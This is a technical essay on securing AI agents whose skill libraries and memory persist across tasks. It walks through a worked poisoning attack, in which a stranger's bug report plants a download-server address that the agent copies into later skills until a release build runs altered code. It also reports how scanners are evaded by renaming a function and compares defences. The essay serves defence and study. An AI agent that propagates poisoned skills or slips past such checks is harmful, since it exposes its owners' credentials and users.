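In *AfterDeleteBench*, Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues (2026) measured a simpler version of the problem with private data. They put a secret code in an agent's memory, created a summary that included it, and deleted the original message. When asked a single question, the agent still revealed the code in roughly two thirds of cases. Matching agents that had never received the code never revealed it.

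It is hardly surprising that the code survived, because the model was Qwen2.5-7B, which is small and old, and the summary repeated the stored messages word for word. In a second, more revealing experiment, the memory contained only the separate parts of a code and a public rule for combining them, so a search for the complete code would have found nothing to delete. Three models still reconstructed the code in 62% to 99% of cases.

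When the researchers removed or rebuilt every summary that drew on the deleted message, they recovered no secrets. The benchmark had a complete record of which summary came from which message, but few real agents are likely to have one. *MEMOREPAIR* (2026) adds that the order of repairs matters, because the owner may have to replace one skill before the agent can safely use another that depends on it.

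Even a complete record would leave the owner with a difficult choice in a case like EVOMAL. The agent could log every skill it read before writing a new one, and the owner could delete everything it wrote after reading a planted skill. DeepSeek saw a planted skill in 120 tasks and copied from it in 64. Deleting the skills from all 120 tasks would remove the infection, but also up to 56 harmless skills.

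## Late 2026: discard the state, or control who may write it

An agent's owner can remove one of the four conditions for an attack, persistence, by deleting everything after each task. Or the owner can keep the skills and control the other three conditions: who can write skills, who reads them and what checks they have to pass. Deleting everything is more reliable, but it removes skills that can make an agent much better at work it has done before.

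### A new container for each task

Researchers recommended fresh machines for GitHub's self-hosted runners in 2023, and the same remedy works for agents. The owner runs each task in a new container and destroys the container afterwards. Because this deletes every file, harmful or not, nobody has to recognise an attack. The main drawback is the time spent reinstalling software.

Discarding the state works only if each new container starts without data from earlier ones. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026) describes a platform on which data from one container was still available in later ones. The platform's containers also had unrestricted internet access, so an attacker could have sent data out during the first task without leaving anything behind.

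A larger gap exists by design, because an agent that learns skills has to keep them in a folder outside the container and connect that folder to each new container. A fresh container with an old skill library is therefore much like a fresh GitHub runner that restores an old cache, as the delayed attacks in the SkillHarm tests showed.

*Plant, Persist, Trigger* (2026) compared attacks stored in the conversation, the agent's memory and its reusable skills. Across 1,896 test cases, skills were the most vulnerable overall. Agents that resisted most attacks within a single request still fell for delayed ones. Starting a new container and a new conversation can therefore leave the skills, the most vulnerable store, in place. *Stateful Agent Backdoors* (2026) recommends that sandboxes for sensitive tasks also restrict memory and shared files, but it leaves open how well this would work and how much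 less useful it would make the agents.

### Three tasks and one skill library

Suppose the three maintainers now use an AI agent. Each task gets a new container, and every container can read and write the same skill library.

1. On Monday, the agent investigates a bug that a stranger has reported. According to the report, the tests need packages from a particular download server, which the stranger controls. The packages are harmless that day and the tests run. The agent saves a skill for setting up the tests, including the server's address. This task has no secrets.
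2. On Wednesday, a maintainer asks the agent to write a skill for preparing a clean build. The agent uses Monday's skill as an example and copies the server's address into the new one.
3. On Friday, a maintainer asks the agent to publish a release. The agent loads Wednesday's skill and downloads a package from the stranger's server, which now supplies an altered version. The build runs the stranger's code while the container holds the publishing credential.

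The fresh containers made no difference to this attack. The skills also contain only an address, not malicious code, and many companies have good reasons to use their own download server.

### What a full reset costs

The maintainers could give each new container an empty library. This would stop the attack on Monday evening, however well the stranger had disguised it. Whether it is worth doing depends on how much the agent gains from its old skills.

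The tests of Zep's service by Chalef and colleagues give some idea. At a simulated bank, one of the three weaker models, Claude Haiku 5.5, passed 21.1% of customer service attempts without skills and 36.6% with them, at medium reasoning effort. The average gain depended heavily on how often the stronger model that supplied the skills had solved the task:

| The stronger model's record on the task | Number of tasks | Average gain from skills |
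|---|---|---|
| Solved it in all four attempts | 40 | 17.0 points |
| Solved it in one to three attempts | 27 | 5.0 points |
| Never solved it | 30 | 0.6 points |

Only the gain in the top row is clearly larger than chance. An agent that repeats known procedures therefore loses a lot in a reset, while one that rarely sees the same task twice probably loses much less.

Skills can also help with new tasks. In ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, skills from a small model's own earlier games raised its success rate in rooms it had not seen before from 42.8% to 75.4%. But when each prompt already included a solved example of the same type of chore, the skills raised the rate only from 74.6% to 82.8%, so a good example written by a person can apparently replace much of what the library provides.

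An owner might also make up for lost skills by letting the model think longer. At the simulated bank, two of the three models did better with maximum effort and no skills than with minimum effort and skills, but in a larger test of office administration, all three did better with skills and minimum effort. Skills also cut the text the models processed per successful bank task by 7.0% to 44.6%, so a reset there would raise running costs as well as failures.

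Each container could start with the same set of approved skills, instead of an empty library or one that keeps the agent's changes. Anything the agent added would disappear with the container. Chalef and colleagues did something similar at the bank. They froze a copy of the library before the weaker models started, so the gains in the table came from skills those models could read but not change.

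### Read-only and separate libraries

A less drastic rule is to make the library read-only for low-trust tasks. GitHub now does this with the default branch's cache, so jobs that outsiders can trigger may read it but not write to it. Under the same rule, Monday's agent could still use existing skills to investigate the bug but could not save the stranger's address, which removes the write condition.

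However, the agent would stop learning from low-trust tasks. If it answers customers' emails, those tasks could be nearly all of its work. A separate, trusted process would have to create new skills.

An agent's low-trust tasks are also harder to identify. A rule like GitHub's, which depends on who can start a job, would have trusted Monday's task if a maintainer had asked for it. A better rule might let every task start with permission to save skills, then withdraw that permission once the agent reads anything from outside. It is unclear how much agents could still learn under this rule, since agents that do useful work read a lot of outside text.

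Alternatively, low-trust tasks could save skills to their own library, which trusted tasks never read. The agent could then keep getting better at investigating bugs, but Monday's skill would not be available on Wednesday or Friday, which removes the reading condition. Trusted tasks would have less experience to learn from, and the owner would have to prevent people from copying skills between the libraries for convenience.

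Many services separate libraries by user or customer instead, which protects one customer from another's malicious requests. This separation does not help when the harmful text reaches the customer's own agent through a website or an email. In Zep's service, each library belongs to one deployed agent. Only a person can publish a skill to another library, and the skill must pass that library's checks. All three tasks in the example would still share a library unless the maintainers set up a separate agent for releases.

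### Scanners at the library's entrance

Owners who want agents to keep learning from outside material need a way to reject bad skills. Rejecting them addresses the checking condition and, when it works, is the least intrusive remedy because good skills remain available to every task.

*Agent Skill Security* (Badhe and Tiwari, 2026) tested such checks on 327 ordinary skills from a public repository and on six types of attack. A rule-based check looked for missing signatures, altered files, suspicious version changes, excessive permissions and known dangerous code. A second check used a language model to compare a skill's behavior with its description and requested permissions.

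| Check | Malicious skills admitted | Good skills rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Rules only | 52.9% | 0% |
| Language model only | 42.9% | 20.0% |
| Both | 7.9% | 20.0% |

The two checks work well together because they catch different things. Rules can find a file that someone changed after signing it, while a language model can detect that a supposed calendar tool reads passwords. Rejecting one good skill in five may be acceptable for an agent that can easily rewrite it. It would be more annoying in a public marketplace, where a person has to find out why their skill failed.

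Badhe and Tiwari also treat every update as a new submission. This matters for skills that agents revise often, because the owner can't learn anything about the tenth version by checking the first.

These results come from skills that an attacker altered directly. Skills that an agent has rewritten can be much harder to catch, as Wu and colleagues found in their EVOMAL experiments. They tested existing detectors on both the eight skills the attacker had planted and the malicious skills that agents later wrote by copying them:

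| Detector | Planted skills caught | Ordinary library skills wrongly flagged | Agent-written malicious skills caught | Clean agent-written skills wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocklist of names | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Code scanner | 100% | 8% | 85% | 19% |
| Code scanner, after a one-line change to the attack | 25% | 8% | 7% | 19% |
| Safety classifier | 25% | 1% | 2% | 7% |
| Prompt injection classifier | 100% | 47% | 11% | 43% |

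The code scanner's good initial results came from reacting to one function for sending data over the internet. When the researchers used a different function for the same purpose, the scanner missed nearly all the agents' copies. The injection classifier caught every planted skill but would also have removed more than 100 of the library's 232 ordinary skills. It was of little use against the agents' copies, where it flagged clean skills more often than malicious ones.

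Checking a skill when the agent tries to save it can stop the skill from spreading but still be too late for the task that created it. Wu and colleagues ran such a check using a filter written specifically for this attack. It kept every infected skill out of the library, but in 49 of 153 tasks, the agent had already run the new skill and sent the fake credentials to the test server. Attackers could also get past this filter by renaming one function.

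Functional tests check whether a skill does its job, so the maintainers' clean-build skill would pass them as long as the stranger's server supplied harmless packages. To catch it, someone would have to test where the packages come from, which requires knowing what to look for.

### An instruction not to copy

Wu and colleagues had much better results when they added a short security note to the system prompt (the standing instructions that the owner gives a model). They warned the agent that comments describing code as required may be signs of an attack, and told it not to copy such comments, or the helper functions that came with them, unless the task needed them.

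On the main benchmark and a second, harder one, the six models wrote malicious skills in at most 1.8% of tasks with the note, compared with up to 41.8% without it. None of the copied code contacted the test server. The highest rate in any test was 6.7%, or one task in 15. The note kept working when the researchers renamed everything it mentioned or presented the harmful code as a compliance requirement.

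The note didn't significantly reduce the share of tasks that the agents completed, but it made them copy harmless code less often. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the copying rate fell from 13.7% to 2.0%. This seems a minor drawback, though an owner who wants agents to reuse one another's code might notice it.

The exact instruction matters a lot. The successful note described the attacker's trick and what the agent should do about it. When a general warning to be careful replaced that note, DeepSeek still wrote malicious skills in about 30% of tasks. This fits the SkillHarm results, in which a general warning about harmful skills did little.

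That is also its main weakness. The stranger's bug report in the example contains no block of code marked as required, so the note might not stop the agent from copying the server's address on Wednesday. An attacker who knew the note's wording could also design a skill to get around it, which Wu and colleagues did not test. Owners of similar agents should probably use a note anyway because it takes little effort to add, but they will have to update it as attacks change.

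### What a signature proves

Software publishers have used digital signatures for decades to show who released a file and that nobody has changed it since. Signatures can protect a skill library in the same way. In the delayed SkillHarm attacks, a signature check before the second task would have detected the rewritten file.

A signature can't show whether the signer had been misled. In the example, the maintainers' agent writes Monday's skill and signs it with its own key. On Friday, the signature on Wednesday's skill is also valid, because the authorised agent wrote it and nobody has changed the file. The stranger influenced the agent before it signed anything. TanStack's malicious packages had valid provenance for a similar reason.

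A signed record would help here if it also listed what the agent had read. Monday's record would include the stranger's bug report, and Wednesday's would include Monday's skill. The release task could reject any skill with an outsider's text among its sources. This rule would also exclude many good skills, but it would catch this one even if nobody recognised the address as suspicious.

### The quarantine gate

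Wu and colleagues also designed a stricter use of signatures and analysed it mathematically. This design splits the skill library into two parts. Agents can search only the first part, where a trusted curator has signed every skill and listed it in a log. Anything an agent writes goes into the second part, a quarantine area.

They proved that if an agent has written an infected skill *s′*, then for any later task *x*

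Pr[*s′* ∈ *R*(*x*, *L*)] ≤ negl(λ)

Here *R*(*x*, *L*) is the set of skills that the search returns from library *L*, and λ measures the strength of the signature scheme. The right-hand side is the chance of forging a signature, which approaches zero as λ grows. In practice, no later task will find the infected skill. The log also records where each approved skill is stored, so an agent can't get around the rule by copying an approved skill's signature.

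This holds for any model and any disguise, which no scanner can offer. But it depends on several assumptions:

- The agent can't obtain the curator's key or persuade the curator to sign its skills.
- Nobody moves an agent's skill out of quarantine.
- The agent can't see quarantined skills another way, such as through error messages or summaries of earlier work.

Most of the protection comes from the second assumption, that nobody ever approves the agent's skills. Later tasks can't find unapproved skills, and the signatures mainly stop anyone from bypassing approval. The gate doesn't stop a malicious skill that the curator approved by mistake. An agent can still copy from such a skill and run the result in each new task, although these copies no longer spread.

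The gate stops the agent from improving itself. The agent can still write skills, but neither it nor any other agent will use them later. Starting each container with a fixed library has about the same effect, except that the gate keeps the quarantined skills available for people to study.

A curator could review the quarantined skills and approve the good ones, but the mathematical guarantee would then no longer apply, and the library's safety would depend on the curator's judgement. A curator with hundreds of similar skills to read may start approving them too quickly. In the example, a careful maintainer might ask why the tests need an unfamiliar download server, but the address is one line in a useful skill, and the maintainer might reasonably assume that a colleague had chosen it.

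### The safeguards in Zep's service

Zep's service lets agents learn automatically and combines several checks. Chalef and colleagues explain that, by default, a skill can enter the library without human approval, because waiting for a person would delay its benefits. An owner can require approval for every skill or only for skills that use certain tools, such as those that move money. Only a logged-in person can approve a skill, so an agent with stolen access keys can't approve its own work.

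Before that, the service scans each proposed skill for private data and for instructions that came from a tool's output. If two verifiers disagree about whether the original task succeeded, the skill can't enter automatically.

These rules would stop many crude attacks, but verifying that a task succeeded doesn't show that every step was harmless. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, the attacker's records described real tasks with successful results and one harmful addition. An external test of the finished spreadsheet could confirm the result without detecting the addition.

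Zep's service can also create a skill from a single successful task, with stricter checks and a lower starting rank. It treats the skill as better supported once a second task supports it, and counts a task and its retries as one. An attacker therefore can't gain support by repeating a failed task, but two different tasks could still come from the same person. Chen and colleagues' pilot defence instead counted separate users, who are harder to fake than separate tasks.

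The search ranking combines this support with the skill's later record. Each skill has a weight

*w* = (*k* × *n*/(*n* + 1) + *s*) / (*k* + *t*)

where *n* is the number of supporting tasks, *t* is the number of later uses with a verified result, *s* is the number of those that succeeded, and *k* sets how much the original support counts. With *k* = 4, a skill from one task starts at 0.50. After ten successful uses it reaches (2 + 10)/14, or about 0.86.

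This is a sensible way to promote useful skills and demote broken ones, but it would also promote a harmful skill that does its job. The maintainers' build skill would gain weight with each successful build until the stranger changed the packages. Many of the successful attacks in the SkillHarm tests were of this kind.

Chalef and colleagues tested whether the skills were useful but did not test the safeguards against attackers, so it is still unknown how often a determined attacker could get through. Their design covers more of the problem than a scanner alone, especially because it records the evidence behind each skill.

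### Finding and deleting the descendants

Some bad skills will get past any of these checks, and the owner then has to clean up. Suppose the maintainers discover on Thursday that the download server is malicious. Deleting Monday's skill is easy, but they also have to find Wednesday's, which has a different name and purpose.

*Always-On Agents* reviewed 435 works and found that only 27 offered any way to roll back an agent's stored state. None of the works reported how often recovery succeeded or what resources it required.

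*MEMOREPAIR* describes how recovery could work if the system records the inputs to every note, summary and skill. When someone deletes or corrects an item, the system withdraws everything that depends on it. It then tries to rebuild the withdrawn items from material that is still valid, and returns them to use only if they pass its tests. On Thursday, the maintainers would delete Monday's skill, and Wednesday's would become unavailable immediately.

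In tests on two benchmarks, six existing memory systems left 69.8% to 94.3% of the affected items in use. With complete records, *MEMOREPAIR* left none, because it is designed to withdraw every item on the list before doing anything else. The tests used ordinary deletions and corrections rather than attacks, but the same method should apply to attacks.

The records have to be nearly complete. When the researchers removed 1% of the links between items, 17.7% of the affected items stayed in use, and when they removed 5%, 61.8% did. A missing link near the start of a chain can hide everything after it. An agent that copies from a skill without recording that it read the skill would create such a gap.

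Rebuilding is much less successful than withdrawing. After deletions, the system restored 22.4% of the items it considered for repair in one benchmark and 5.1% in the other. Many items couldn't exist without the deleted information. An owner can therefore expect to lose most of what the agent derived from a poisoned source, including some useful work.

When a person deletes a record of past work in Zep's service, every skill that cites the record immediately becomes unavailable, and the service schedules repairs. But a model may also draw on a record without citing it, and a skill influenced by that record could stay in use.

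Protecting the good memories can be harder than removing the bad ones. In *MemSecBench* (2026), 86.3% of poisoned cases passed a test that the repair had removed the harmful memory, but only 62.5% passed a test that the harmless memories were intact. An agent that deletes too much may be safe again, but its library is less useful to its owner.

*memorywire* (2026), which proposes a common format for agents' memory operations, compared seven ways to clean a store that contained 30 planted entries. Deleting everything from untrusted sources scored highest, at 0.64 out of 1. The score depends on removing the planted entries, keeping useful ones and preventing the harmful content from coming back. Wiping the whole store scores zero by definition, so the test can't show whether a full reset would be the better choice.

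No automatic method that left the rest of the store intact could handle a harmful instruction inside an otherwise correct entry from a trusted source. Wednesday's skill fits that description, since it came from a maintainer's request and most of it is useful. A rule based only on who requested the skill would keep it, while one that traces its inputs back to Monday would not. *memorywire* sets such mixed entries aside for a person to review.

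No clean-up can undo everything. *MemTX* (2026) proposes that when a system withdraws a false belief, it should also reverse the actions the agent took because of it and record any it can't reverse. If the maintainers discover the problem on Saturday, they can delete both skills and withdraw the release, but they can't remove it from computers where it is already installed. They can replace a stolen credential, but they can't make it secret again.

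### Where each remedy breaks the chain

The table shows what each remedy would do to the attack on the maintainers if they used it alone.

| Remedy | Condition it removes or weakens | Effect on the attack | Main cost or gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| New container, same library | Persistence, but only for files inside the container | None | Time to install software |
| New container, empty or fixed library | Persistence | Monday's skill disappears with the container | The agent keeps nothing it learns |
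| Read-only library for low-trust tasks | Writing | The agent can't save a skill on Monday | No learning from outside material; the owner must classify tasks correctly |
| Separate library for trusted tasks | Reading | The agent can't find Monday's skill on Wednesday | Less experience for trusted tasks |
| Scanner | Checking | Might reject either skill, but neither contains malicious code | Missed attacks and rejected good skills |
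| Instruction not to copy | Checking | Might stop the agent from copying the address on Wednesday | Works best against the trick it describes |
| Signature alone | None in this case, because nobody tampers with the files | None | False reassurance |
| Quarantine without approvals | Reading | The agent can't find Monday's skill on Wednesday | The agent can't reuse its own skills |
| Quarantine with human review | Checking | Stops the attack if the reviewer questions the server | Reviewers' time and mistakes |
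| Deletion using recorded inputs | Persistence, after discovery | Removes both skills if someone notices before Friday | Complete records; loss of some good skills |

The remedies don't have to apply to every task. The maintainers publish rarely and need only a few skills to do it, so they could write those skills themselves and give the release task no access to the agent's library. The agent could keep learning from bug reports, and Monday's mistake would affect only tasks without a publishing credential. This is close to Khan's advice to use caches for tests but not for releases. That advice is harder to apply to a personal assistant, which may need what it learned from an email in the morning to make a payment in the afternoon.
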